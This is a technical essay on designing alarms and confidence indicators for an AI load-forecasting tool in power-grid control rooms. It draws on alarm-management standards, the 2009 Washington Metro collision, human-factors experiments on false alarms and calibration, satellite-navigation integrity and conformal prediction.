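A single threshold on a noisy measurement can produce a chattering alarm, which switches on and off repeatedly. Suppose the alarm sounds whenever the AI forecast and the power-flow study differ by more than eight points, and the difference wavers between 7.5 and 8.5. A deadband prevents this by setting a lower threshold for switching off, so the alarm starts above eight points and stops only when the difference falls below five.

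A delay makes the alarm wait until the condition has lasted for a set time. This prevents alarms over brief differences, such as those that arise when one program updates before the other. If chance alone produced an excessive difference in 2% of readings, and the readings were independent, three such readings in a row would occur in only 0.0008% of cases. The real gain is smaller because the same weather affects consecutive readings, so they aren't independent. With a reading every five minutes, waiting for the third also leaves the operator ten minutes less to respond.

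Suppression keeps an alarm from sounding even though its condition is present. Designers can build it in so that, if the loss of one weather feed makes the forecasts for 40 lines unreliable, a single alarm for the feed replaces 40 alarms for the lines. Operators can also temporarily silence a nuisance alarm, which is called shelving. The IChemE Safety Centre recommends controls such as a time limit, after which the alarm returns. Without a limit, the next shift might take a shelved monitor's silence as evidence that the AI function is healthy. The controller at Zurich in 2002 made a similar assumption about a conflict alert that technicians had taken out of service.

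### How many alarms an operator can handle

The standards also include benchmark rates, which come from industry practice with large, centrally controlled plants. IChemE Safety Centre collects them in a table and advises other industries to adjust them:

| Measure, for each operator console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
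| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Stale alarms, active for a day or so | Fewer than 5 (ISA and IEC) or 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when fewer than five arrive in the same span. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account in which Esso investigators counted 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift, an average of about 118 every ten minutes.

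An average alarm rate can hide bad periods. An example hosted by Emerson, which supplies control systems, averages 16.5 alarms an hour, just below its action limit of 18, but a timeline of the same data shows long stretches of unacceptable performance. The magazine Chemical Engineering lists purely informational messages as a common cause of high alarm rates, and a new AI function could easily add many such messages.

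A limit of one alarm every ten minutes on average allows 72 in a 12-hour shift, for the AI function and the rest of the plant combined. If the AI function's monitor checks forecasts for 200 lines every hour and raises a false alarm in 1% of checks, it produces 24 false alarms a shift, a third of the limit. Grouping the lines by region or raising the threshold would reduce the number.

AI alarms are also likely to arrive when operators are already busy with ordinary alarms. A storm that trips several lines sets off many ordinary alarms and also puts the grid in a state that was rare in the tool's training data, so the monitor reports unfamiliar inputs and large disagreements between models at the same time. According to the IChemE Safety Centre, operators flooded with alarms tend to abandon them and look for the cause some other way. Grouping the AI alarms into one message that the forecasts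 are unreliable in the present conditions would at least reduce the number of messages operators receive.

ISA warns that a good alarm system can deteriorate as sensors and process conditions change, and recommends measuring its performance regularly. The grid tool's thresholds also need review after every retraining, because a new model has a different pattern of normal errors.

### The Washington Metro, June 2009

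On 22 June 2009 a Washington Metro train ran into a stopped train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people, including the moving train's driver. *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), traces the accident to a fault that had set off alarms for five days.

Metro located its trains with track circuits. A transmitter sends an electrical signal along a section of rail to a receiver. When a train enters the section, its wheels divert the signal, and the control system marks the section as occupied. On 17 June technicians replaced a component of one circuit and had to raise the transmitter's power. A stray signal through the equipment racks then became strong enough for the receiver to register it as the real one. From that day the circuit missed almost every train that entered the section.

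On 22 June a slow train lost its speed command in the faulty section and stopped entirely within it. The control system treated the section as empty and commanded the following train to travel at 55 miles an hour. Its driver could not see the stopped train until it was too late to brake.

The software in Metro's control centre could detect such failures. About 3,000 times a week, it raised an alarm because a section appeared empty when the neighbouring sections indicated that a train was there. It raised another 5,000 alarms a week for sections that appeared occupied but had no train. About 100 of the system's 3,000 circuits caused most of both kinds of alarm. Metro had classed these alarms as minor because there were so many. If nobody acknowledged a minor alarm within 60 seconds, the software acknowledged and deleted it.

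These 8,000 alarms come to about 48 an hour. The centre had three consoles, each showing alarms only for its own part of the railway. If the alarms were evenly spread, each console received between two and three every ten minutes from this source alone, which exceeds the level that the IChemE Safety Centre rates as poor.

The NTSB could not establish what controllers were supposed to do about the alarms. It concluded that the number of alarms would have desensitised them, and that nobody could have expected them to foresee the collision. NTSB investigator Ruben Payan told a hearing that workers were ignoring the alarms because there were so many (Tyson, Washington Post, 2010).

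One of Metro's attempts to reduce the clutter created another risk. Faulty circuits produced more than 1,000 "ghost" trains on the displays each week. To remove them, the software deleted any train whose track sections had all appeared empty for 30 seconds, and raised no alarm. The same rule could delete a real train standing on a faulty circuit. Repairing the 100 worst circuits would have removed most of the false alarms without hiding anything.

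### Should operators receive alarms about slow drift?

One argument for putting drift on the operators' alarm list is that operators use the forecasts at night, when the engineers are asleep. If the tool starts underestimating loading by several points, every decision that relies on it leaves too little margin. Experience at FirstEnergy also shows that technical staff can receive a warning and not pass it on to the operators.

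However, the error count takes about ten days to detect a doubled error rate, so reporting it ten minutes sooner makes little difference. Operators would have no defined response to the alarm beyond calling an engineer, and it might stay on the alarm list for weeks while engineers retrained the model. The IChemE Safety Centre would consider it stale after about a day, and operators soon stop noticing stale alarms.

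Metro's changes after the crash combined both approaches. Its engineers began to search the recorded data twice a day for track circuits that had failed to detect a train. The NTSB also wanted automatic real-time alerts, because the search could find a circuit only after it had failed. Metro first set out to develop a method with fewer false alarms. By November 2009 it was testing a version that sent its findings to an on-call engineer within minutes. Metro was also considering whether the alarm should cut the speed commands without waiting for a person.

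A circuit that has lost a train is an emergency, though, and a forecasting tool whose error rate has risen to 10% usually isn't. For the grid tool, it makes more sense to send drift to the engineers and reserve the alarm for situations in which drift changes an imminent decision. Suppose the tool's forecasts were normally within four points of the true loading, and drift has widened this to nine. A line forecast at 93% of its limit was safe before and may now be overloaded. The alarm rule could be:

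forecast loading + current error margin ≥ 100%, within the next hour

The operator responds to this alarm by running the power-flow study for that line. At night, when no line exceeds 60%, the rule produces no alarm. Operators still need to know about the drift, but a notice is enough.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that degradation begins in one of every 1,000 shifts. The monitor checks the AI function once a shift, catches 95% of degradations and gives a false alarm in 1% of healthy shifts. This sounds like a good check, but in 100,000 shifts it produces:

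- 100 shifts with degradation, of which the check catches 95
- 99,900 healthy shifts, in which it gives 999 false alarms

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are true. Most are false because healthy shifts, in which any alarm is a false one, far outnumber degraded shifts.

One way to reduce false alarms is to raise an alarm only when two different checks both detect degradation. Suppose each check detects 95% of degradations and gives a false alarm in 1% of healthy shifts, and their errors are independent. Both then detect 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of degradations, and both give a false alarm in 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, of healthy shifts. If 100 of 100,000 shifts are degraded, this produces about 90 true alarms and ten false ones, so about 90% of alarms are true. However, the monitor misses about ten of the 100 degradations, compared with five for a single check.

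The improvement depends almost entirely on whether the two checks raise false alarms independently. A heatwave, for example, might set off both by giving the tool unfamiliar inputs and upsetting the physical calculation that the second check relies on. The next table shows the effect of varying how often the second check repeats a false alarm from the first, assuming that the pair still catches 90% of degradations.

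| Second check repeats a false alarm in | False alarms in 100,000 shifts | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of cases (independent) | 10 | 90% |
| 10% of cases | 100 | 47% |
| 50% of cases | 500 | 15% |

If the second check copies the first, the share returns to about 9%. Metro had a similar weakness. Its control centre display and its collision protection took train positions from the same track circuits, so a faulty circuit caused errors in both. The display could mark a circuit as suspect by comparing it with its neighbours, but it had no separate source for the train's position. Engineers can use past data to estimate how much an AI function's two checks overlap, by counting how often both gave a false alarm in the same shift.

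When an alarm requires both checks to agree, a miss by either one prevents it, so missing the same degradations does less harm than missing different ones. Two checks that always missed the same cases would still catch 95%.

Designers can also sound the alarm when either check detects something. If the checks are independent, this rule catches 99.75% of degradations, but only about 5% of the alarms are true. The rule could suit a message to engineers, who have time to investigate, better than an alarm in the control room.

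The share of alarms that are true also rises with how often degradation occurs (the base rate). If degradation begins in one of 20 shifts just after a supplier's update, 83% of the single check's alarms are true. The monitor could therefore use a single check for a week after each update and require two at other times.

### Choosing the threshold

Each check also has its own threshold. *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens, Dixon and Johnson, 2006) distinguishes an aid's reliability from its threshold, which sets the balance between misses and false alarms. Reducing both kinds of error requires better measurements.

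The best balance depends on what each mistake costs. Let *F* be the cost of responding to a false alarm, *M* the harm from ignoring a real degradation, and *p* the probability that an alarm is true. Responding is worthwhile when the expected harm from ignoring the alarm exceeds the expected waste:

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

If responding to an alarm takes 20 minutes and ignoring a real degradation does as much harm as losing 1,000 minutes, responding is worthwhile when the probability *p* that the alarm is true exceeds about 2%. An alarm that is true 9% of the time is therefore well worth answering, even though it is usually false.

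With the base rate π, the same reasoning gives the threshold for the evidence. The monitor should sound the alarm when

P(evidence | degraded) / P(evidence | healthy) > (1 − π)/π × *F*/*M*

For a base rate of one in 1,000 and the costs above, the right-hand side is 999 × 0.02, or about 20, so the alarm should sound when the evidence is at least about 20 times as probable in a degraded system as in a healthy one. If degradation were ten times as common, a ratio of about two would be enough.

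The single check meets this standard because it raises an alarm 95 times as often in a degraded shift as in a healthy one. With two shifts a day, its 1% false alarm rate means about seven false alarms a year, which hardly affects the benchmark alarm rates. However, the calculation assumes that operators respond to every alarm, and they may not after ten false alarms in a row.

### How false alarms and misses change behaviour

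Meyer (2001), in *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings*, separated compliance with an alarm from reliance on its silence. This distinction suggests that false alarms should reduce compliance, because people learn that an alarm often means nothing. After misses, people should rely less on silence and spend more time checking for themselves, because they have learned that a problem can occur without an alarm.

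Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, tested imperfect alarms in two experiments with 32 and 24 participants, who flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched for system failures with the alarm's help. Participants handled system failures less well when the alarm was prone to false alarms, and did worse on their other tasks when it was prone to misses, presumably because they were watching the systems themselves.

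The separation was less clear in a later experiment with 32 students. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that an alarm prone to misses seemed to affect only reliance, while one prone to false alarms reduced both. People who have seen repeated false alarms may also come to doubt the alarm when it is silent. False alarms also hurt overall performance more than misses did.

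*Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports an experiment in which about nine in ten participants answered roughly the same proportion of alarms as were true. If grid operators did this with the single check, their compliance would fall to 9% of alarms, and they would respond to only about 8% of all degradations. If two independent checks had to agree before an alarm sounded, they would respond to about 81%, even though the monitor would detect slightly fewer degradations. By this measure the stricter rule is far better, although under the cost formula, operators should answer every alarm with either rule.

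Frequent false alarms don't always make professionals ignore true ones. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), by Wickens and colleagues, examined recorded alerts from five US air traffic control centres. Nearly half the alerts were false, but controllers at the centres with more false alerts were no slower or less likely to respond to true ones. These controllers could check an alert against their radar within seconds. An operator who receives an alarm about an AI forecast may have no quick way to check it, so she is probably more tempted to dismiss it.

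In theory, operators can rely a good deal on the absence of an alarm. If the monitor is working, then after a shift without an alarm, the chance that degradation has just begun unnoticed is about one in 20,000 with the single check and one in 10,000 with the pair. If the degradation lasts, the monitor may also detect it on the next shift, unless whatever caused the miss persists.

### Is there a minimum reliability?

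In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens and Dixon (2007) proposed a minimum reliability of about 70% for automated aids. Combining results from 20 studies, they found that people performed worse with an aid below this level than with no aid. Reliability affected performance more when people had a high workload.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the reliability threshold at around 75% and explains how a poor aid can do harm. People depend on an aid less as it becomes less reliable, but below the threshold they may still use it when they would do better to ignore it. If everyone ignored bad aids completely, the aids would do little harm beyond distracting people.

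However, the percentage of correct answers is a poor standard for a monitor of rare events. The single check in the example is right in 99% of shifts, yet 91% of its alarms are false. A broken monitor that never sounded would be right in 99.9% of shifts. The 75% figure corresponds to a sensitivity, *d*′, of 1.35. Sensitivity measures how well an aid separates faulty from healthy cases, regardless of its threshold. The single check has a *d*′ of about 4.0, but most of its alarms are still false because degradation is so rare.

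The threshold also depends on how one measures accuracy. Researchers for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) looked for a valid minimum accuracy for a program that predicts conflicts between aircraft. They noted that its accuracy could appear very high or very low depending on the method of analysis. The same tool can pass or fail depending on whether one counts aircraft pairs, alerts or minutes.

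A fixed minimum also does not account for how well people perform without the aid. An aid that is right 65% of the time may hurt a radiologist who is right 80% of the time, but it could help an operator who has no way of noticing drift. The 70% figure is useful as a warning that a weak aid can do harm, but it is far too lenient as an acceptance limit for a health monitor. Engineers should specify the monitor's detection rate and false alarm rate separately.

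### Alarms that show how likely the problem is

An ordinary alarm is either on or off, so one based on weak evidence looks the same as one based on strong evidence. A likelihood alarm has several levels that show how likely a problem is. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested the idea in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988). Participants did a tracking task while deciding whether four numbers came from a normal or an abnormal condition. An automated monitor gave its estimate in colours or synthetic speech. The graded alarms helped people divide their attention between the tasks and did not necessarily add to their mental load.

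*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) compared graded and ordinary alarms more directly. Only some participants could check alarms against the underlying data. With graded alarms, people reported more trust, complied more often and did better both at responding to alarms and at their other task. Being able to check the data improved responses to both kinds of alarm. It also took time from the other task, but only with ordinary alarms, probably because people checked too many of them.

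The grid tool could show a yellow warning when one check detects something and a red alarm when both do. If the checks are independent, the red alarm is correct 90% of the time. The yellow warning is correct only about once in 200 cases, because the other check detecting nothing is good evidence that nothing is wrong. Yellow warnings would also be about 20 times as frequent as red alarms. They belong in the engineers' log, and the monitor needs a finer measure of the evidence to give operators a useful middle level.

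In *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation*, Yang and colleagues (2017) found signs that graded information can weaken the "cry wolf" effect, in which people begin to reject a system after repeated false alarms. Their laboratory tasks had frequent alarms, however. A grid operator might see one alarm in seven weeks, which gives her far less practice in learning what each level means.

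The grid tool could instead show her how reliable its alarms are, but the choice of number matters. In *Not All Information Is Equal* (2020), Du, Huang and Yang gave 60 participants an imperfect threat detector and described its accuracy in different ways. Participants used the detector more appropriately and scored higher when they knew how often its alarms and all-clear signals were correct than when they knew how often it caught threats and how often it correctly stayed silent. To judge an alarm from the second pair of figures, a reader has to work out the effect of the base rate. The label on the grid tool's alarm should therefore read "nine in ten of these alarms are real", and the 90% detection rate should go in the engineers' manual.

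## What should a quality indicator show beside an AI output?

Most of the time no alarm is sounding, and a quality indicator should show the grid operator how far she can rely on the forecast when she makes a decision. A single percentage labelled "confidence" can mix up three things: the certainty the model assigns to this output, how accurate the system has been lately, and whether its inputs are valid.

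### Confidence, recent accuracy and valid inputs

A model usually calculates its confidence together with the output. Recent accuracy lags behind because it depends on ground truth, and input validity comes from the checks on sensors and data feeds. Each responds to different kinds of trouble:

| Situation | Model's confidence | Recent accuracy | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A storm makes the next hours hard to predict | Low | Normal | Valid |
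| A thermometer sticks at 12 °C in a heatwave | Normal | Falls once meter readings arrive | Invalid |
| New batteries change how a line loads | Normal | Falls over days or weeks | Valid |

The operator's response also depends on the cause. In the storm, she can leave more room on the lines it affects. With a stuck thermometer, she should doubt the forecasts for one area until someone replaces the reading. With the batteries, she needs a larger margin on every forecast for the lines near them. If the screen showed only a combined score of 80%, she couldn't tell which of these to do. Microsoft's *Pattern 2D*, design guidance for AI products, recommends that a low-performance alert give people something to act on, such as a condition to correct or a reason to supervise the system more closely. It also warns against giving more information than a person can take in at that moment.

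Recent accuracy is easier to judge as a count than as a percentage. At 20 checked forecasts a day, "91 of the last 100 forecasts were right" covers five days. A healthy tool with a 5% error rate would do at least that badly about one time in 16, so a small dip is weak evidence that the tool has degraded. A count over the last 1,000 forecasts would be steadier but would still include results from seven weeks ago.

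### How a model stays confident while it gets worse

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) uses rain forecasts as an example. When a calibrated model gives an 80% chance of rain, it rains about 80% of the time. If it rains on only 70% of the days with a 90% forecast, the model is overconfident, as modern neural networks often are.

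Engineers can correct overconfidence without retraining the model. Nizri and colleagues trained a rain model on about ten years of Australian weather records and then applied isotonic regression, which replaces each stated probability with one based on how often similar forecasts came true. The average gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency of rain shrank from about nine percentage points to less than one. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 79.5% to 79.7%.

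A calibrated model can still be unhelpful. If the grid tool is right 95% of the time and puts "95%" beside every forecast, the label is correct on average but doesn't help the operator decide which forecast to check.

Drift can worsen calibration without changing any of the confidence values. The model calculates its confidence from its inputs with a fixed formula, and the new batteries leave those inputs unchanged, so the confidence stays the same. Of 1,000 forecasts marked 95%, about 950 used to be right. If the error rate doubles, only about 900 are right, but all 1,000 are still marked 95%. Isotonic regression doesn't prevent this, because the engineers fitted it to the old record.

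### Pilots and drivers with a changing indicator

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a continually updated display of an aid's confidence with 30 instructor pilots. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network helping them to detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of them knew only how reliable the aid was overall, which gave them no reason to doubt it on one approach more than on another. The other half saw the confidence display. They had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing, were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

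The driving experiments used conventional or simulated automation. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) showed some drivers a symbol when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, these drivers had more time left before a collision than drivers without the symbol. They were also more aware that the system could fail, yet they trusted it more. This is some evidence against the worry that showing uncertainty will put users off.

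In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019) tested a graded display and also measured its drawbacks. For 20 minutes, 34 drivers in a simulator searched for targets on a tablet while the car drove itself through varying fog. Half saw an animated heartbeat with its rate shown as a number, which rose from 50 beats a minute in clear air to 140 in thick fog. At the end, the automation failed once, seven seconds before the car would have hit a stopped vehicle.

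| Measure | With the display | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 2.8 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.6 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| Time until the driver took over | 2.1 seconds | 2.4 seconds (not a significant difference) |

The drivers with the display were better prepared because they had already begun to watch the road as the fog thickened, though they didn't react significantly faster. Drivers without the display could see the same fog, but their trust in the automation stayed the same however thick the fog was.

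The display took up attention. Shortly before the failure, drivers spent about 12% of their viewing time on it. They reported more effort and completed less of the search task, even in clear air, when there was no problem to display. They particularly disliked having to keep checking it for changes. A grid operator with an indicator beside each of 200 lines could have the same complaint.

In an earlier experiment, a continuous display seemed to free attention instead. Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, gave half of 24 drivers a picture of what their cruise control was doing. A yellow shape moved down the screen as the gap to the car ahead closed, and it grew as the two cars approached each other. Dashed lines marked the point beyond which the cruise control could not brake hard enough. In heavy traffic, where the car ahead often braked too hard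 for the cruise control to handle, drivers with the display braked sooner and had no collisions, while the other group had five.

Drivers with the display also answered spoken questions faster, in 2.9 seconds instead of 4.1 during the rain drives, and no less accurately. That task relied on hearing, while Kunze's drivers needed their eyes for both the search and the heartbeat. This probably explains much of the difference between the two results. Control room work is mostly visual, so Kunze and colleagues' result is safer to plan with.

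Seppelt and Lee's display did not help when rain made the sensor fail. Its shape faded from yellow to grey as the rain got heavier, and froze whenever the sensor lost the car ahead. Seppelt and Lee concluded that the fading had masked the freezing, which was the sign of failure. Drivers had also switched the cruise control off for much of the rain, so the experiment recorded few failures to compare. Still, a frozen shape is easy to mistake for a steady situation, as FirstEnergy's flat chart lines were in 2003. If an input is missing, the indicator should remove the value or cross it out, not just fade it.

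The drivers' reliance also lagged behind the system's performance. For failures of the same size, they used the cruise control more when conditions were worsening than when conditions were improving. A grid operator may likewise keep avoiding a forecast for some time after its indicator returns to normal.

### People who see an AI adviser's confidence

All these displays reflected real changes in what the automation could do. But after drift, an indicator may show high confidence in wrong answers. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) studied the effect on 184 people who solved 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. Half the advice was right, and each piece was labelled with high, medium or low confidence. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when high confidence went with right advice and low confidence with wrong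 advice, but by only two points when the labels were reversed.

The researchers call these two cases "calibrated" and "miscalibrated", but their definition of calibration is stricter than the usual one. A calibrated model, in the usual sense, is still wrong one time in ten when it states 90% confidence, and the experiment would count each of those errors as miscalibration. The experiment therefore shows how strongly people follow a label, whether it is right or wrong, but is weaker evidence of the benefit of calibrating a real model.

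Few people notice when an AI's confidence doesn't match its accuracy. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of participants with an overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. Participants with the overconfident AI misused its advice at a rate of 41%, compared with 28% for those with a well-calibrated AI.

People can learn to correct for an overconfident AI if they get feedback on their judgments. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged 50 times whether an AI was right, using only its stated confidence, and learned after each judgment whether they were correct. With the overconfident AI, the share of its wrong answers that they accepted fell from 62% to 19% over the experiment. When the confidence scale was reversed, so that high confidence meant the answer was probably wrong, 44% of participants never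 learned to use it well.

These were close to ideal conditions for learning. The AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so cleanly that a perfect observer could have scored 97%, and all 50 answers arrived within about nine minutes. A grid operator has much less chance to learn when she sees the meter reading a day later and a colleague was the one who used the forecast, so engineers should correct the AI's confidence for her.

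Several other experiments found that showing confidence or uncertainty had little effect, or a mixed one. They cover different tasks, none of them in a control room:

- In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), an explanation of the AI's uncertainty changed neither people's confidence in their decisions nor how much they said they relied on the AI. The AI's certainty did matter, but by only about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale among people who saw that explanation.
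- In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an experiment on answering questions with AI help, the AI's confidence was not a strong predictor of whether people switched. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.
- In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), clinicians trusted a breast-cancer adviser less and agreed with it less often when its confidence was low. They also took longer over the diagnosis.
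- In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), a forecast that showed its uncertainty made users less confident in their decisions, and adding the forecast's past performance did not significantly change that.

A display that makes people less confident may do no harm, since confidence had no significant relation to how well people did the task in the nurse-scheduling experiment. A control room needs to know whether the display helps operators make better decisions. The best evidence that it can comes from the pilots and drivers, who saw the indicator change while they could still do something useful about it. The experiment on switching suggests that a reason, such as "two weather stations missing", may influence people more than a percentage does.

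### What satellite navigation does instead

An aircraft's satellite receiver has the same problem as the grid tool. If a satellite sends a faulty signal, the position on the display looks as precise as ever. Navigation engineers deal with this under the name of integrity, and their scheme doesn't ask the pilot to interpret a confidence score. It uses four quantities:

| In navigation | Meaning | For the grid forecast |
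|---|---|---|
| Protection level | A bound on the present error, which the receiver keeps recalculating | 9 points, or 15 on a bad day |
| Alert limit | The largest error that the manoeuvre can tolerate | 10 points |
| Time to alert | The longest acceptable delay before a warning | 5 minutes |
| Integrity risk | The accepted chance of an excessive error without a timely warning | 1 in 1,000 forecasts |

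For satellite approaches that guide an aircraft down to about 60 metres above the runway, the vertical alert limit is 35 metres. The warning must come within about six seconds, and the accepted risk is two in ten million per approach.

The receiver calculates how large its position error might be and compares that bound with the limit. It can't measure the actual error; if it could, it would correct it. If the bound exceeds the limit, the pilot must not use the position for this approach, even though the position may be accurate.

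A grid operator faces a similar choice when a line is forecast to run at 90% of its capacity for the next hour. The tolerable error is ten points, because the line would reach its limit if the forecast were that much too low. With an error bound of 9 points, the loading should be 99% at most, and the forecast is usable. With a bound of 15, it could be 105%, so the forecast is not usable for this decision. The same bound of 15 would be fine at night for a line forecast at 60%, where the tolerable error is 40 points. An indicator based only on the model's confidence would not show this difference.

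Engineers can calculate the bound with a method from satellite receivers, which recalculate their position with each satellite left out in turn. The grid tool could repeat its forecast with each weather station left out. Normally the results stay within one point of each other, and adding the tool's ordinary error margin of eight points gives a bound of 9. One afternoon, leaving out a single station raises the forecast from 90% to 97%. Nobody has found the stuck thermometer yet or knows which forecast is right, but the bound on the indicator already grows to 15, because it has to cover the seven-point difference as well as the ordinary margin.

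The bound can be wrong in two ways. If it is 15 and the true error is three points, the operator rejects a good forecast and spends time on a power-flow study. If it is 9 and the true error is 12, she trusts a forecast that could overload the line. A stricter limit on this second, dangerous mistake makes the first more common. If the tool's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation *σ* of 2.43 points, the ordinary margin is

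- 3.29 × *σ* = 8 points for a risk of one in 1,000
- 5.33 × *σ* = 13 points for a risk of one in ten million

A grid company that accepted only as much risk as aviation does would therefore have to reject the 90% forecast even when everything worked. Real forecasting errors also tend to include more extreme values than a normal distribution does, so the margins would have to be even wider.

### Calculating a bound from past errors

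Conformal prediction turns a record of past errors into a bound without assuming a normal distribution. The grid engineer takes 999 past forecasts that the model did not learn from and sorts their errors by size. For a risk of 5%, the bound is the 950th smallest error. In general, with *n* past errors and an accepted risk *α*, it is the error at rank

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The method works because a new forecast from the same conditions is equally likely to have the smallest error of all 1,000, the largest, or any rank in between. The chance that it falls within the lowest 950 ranks is 95%, whatever the model and however its errors are distributed.

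The smaller the accepted risk that an error exceeds the bound, the more past forecasts the engineer needs to set that bound. A risk of one in 1,000 requires at least 999 forecasts, or 50 days of checks at 20 a day, and with 999 the bound is the largest error among them. A risk of two in ten million would require about five million forecasts, or 685 years of checks. For such rare errors, engineers have to rely on physical knowledge and assumptions about the error distribution, as they do in aviation.

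The 95% is also an average over all conditions. If one forecast in five is for a hot afternoon, the bound could hold for only 80% of those and for almost 99% of the rest. Engineers can reduce this problem by calculating a separate bound for hot afternoons, if they have enough data from them.

Drift breaks the guarantee because the new forecast no longer comes from the same conditions as the old ones. If the 95% bound is nine points and the new batteries then make every error 50% larger, the share of errors above nine points rises from 5% to about 19%, assuming the errors are roughly normal. The indicator still shows 9 because it is based on errors recorded before the new batteries.

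Using only the last 100 forecasts would keep the record current, but 100 forecasts are too few to bound a risk of one in 1,000. No formula removes the conflict between needing a long record to bound rare errors and a short one to track drift.

The engineer can also have the software adjust the bound as results arrive, widening it by one step after each error larger than the bound and narrowing it by a nineteenth of a step after each smaller error. These adjustments balance when one error in 20 exceeds the bound, so over a long period the rate stays near 5% even with drift. The software can't make the correction until ground truth arrives, so the bound is too small during the first days after a change. If the health monitor flags possible drift in the meantime, a cautious rule would be to widen every bound by a fixed amount until the engineers have investigated.

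### Numbers, bands, categories and words

The indicator could present the same information in several forms. For a line forecast at 90% with a bound of 15 points, the main options are:

| Form | What the operator sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | "80% likely to stay below the limit" | People misjudge probabilities |
| Band | A bar from 75% to 105%, with the limit marked at 100% | Takes space on a screen with many lines |
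| Category | "Not usable for this decision" | Hides how close the case was |
| Words | "Fairly confident" | Means different things to different people |

Readers disagree about what a percentage means, even though it looks exact. Fregosi and colleagues note that 75% counted as high confidence in one study and medium in another, which is why they used labels in their own experiment. But with labels, the designer still has to decide where "high" begins. The navigation scheme handles this better because it bases the boundary between "usable" and "not usable" on the decision being made.

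According to prospect theory, a theory of how people make risky choices, people also overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Under the formula and the value for US respondents that Nizri and colleagues used, people treat a stated 90% like 79% and a stated 10% like 17%. The researchers therefore tried exaggerating the reported probabilities to cancel the effect. In their rain experiment, 150 people, 30 for each of five versions of the forecast, rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. Their ratings followed the exaggerated probabilities more closely than the calibrated ones, although they said they trusted all versions about equally.

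This correction would cause trouble in a control room. An operator who sees 90% and an engineer whose log shows 79% for the same forecast could not discuss it sensibly, and an operator who counted how often the forecasts were right would conclude that the tool was overconfident. A band with the limit marked on it avoids the problem, because the operator only has to see whether the band crosses the limit.

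There is still no evidence from nuclear control rooms. In *Trustworthiness and Trust*, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025) wrote that adding a language model's confidence to operators' existing displays would need extensive research with users. Their team at Idaho National Laboratory and Old Dominion University was testing colour codes at the time.

The grid tool could reasonably show a category, the reason for it and the numbers together: "Not usable for this decision. 90% ± 15. One weather station disagrees." The indicator could stay blank for lines far below their limits as long as the inputs are valid, which would spare operators some of the constant checking that the drivers in Kunze's study disliked. The screen would then need a separate mark to show that the indicator is still updating.

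### Asking a language model how sure it is

A language model that suggests diagnoses in words usually gives no confidence value. In experiments with 301 participants, UC Irvine (2025) reported a mismatch between how reliable people think such models' answers are and how reliable they are. The easiest remedy would be to prompt the model for a confidence rating and print it beside the diagnosis.

Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models*, tried this at Idaho National Laboratory with an assistant based on GPT-4o, an older model. They asked it what trash racks do in a nuclear plant. It answered correctly that they keep debris out of the cooling water, and described itself as "highly confident". One correct answer is not evidence of calibration, and the researchers warn that a model can be very certain of a wrong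 answer. Similarly, in Tan and colleagues' tests, described earlier, asking a model whether its answer was true worked worst on the errors it made every time.

Lybeck and colleagues also asked each question in three different wordings to see whether the answers agreed. For the stiffness of a nuclear alloy, the assistant gave 211, 207 and 208 gigapascals. All three are about right at room temperature, but the stiffness drops to 125.5 gigapascals at around 1,090 °C, and the assistant never mentioned temperature. An operator who took this agreement as a sign of quality could use a badly wrong value for a hot component. When the researchers asked how stress affects the time operators need, the assistant answered all three times that stress slows them down, and left out that acute stress can also make people act faster, with more mistakes.

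An automatic similarity score would also make a poor indicator. The researchers' method compares words rather than meaning, so two sentences that differ only by the word "not" score as very similar. Two of the stiffness answers scored 95% against each other because they differed only in the number. The remaining answer scored about 63% against them, mainly because it added a sentence of advice.

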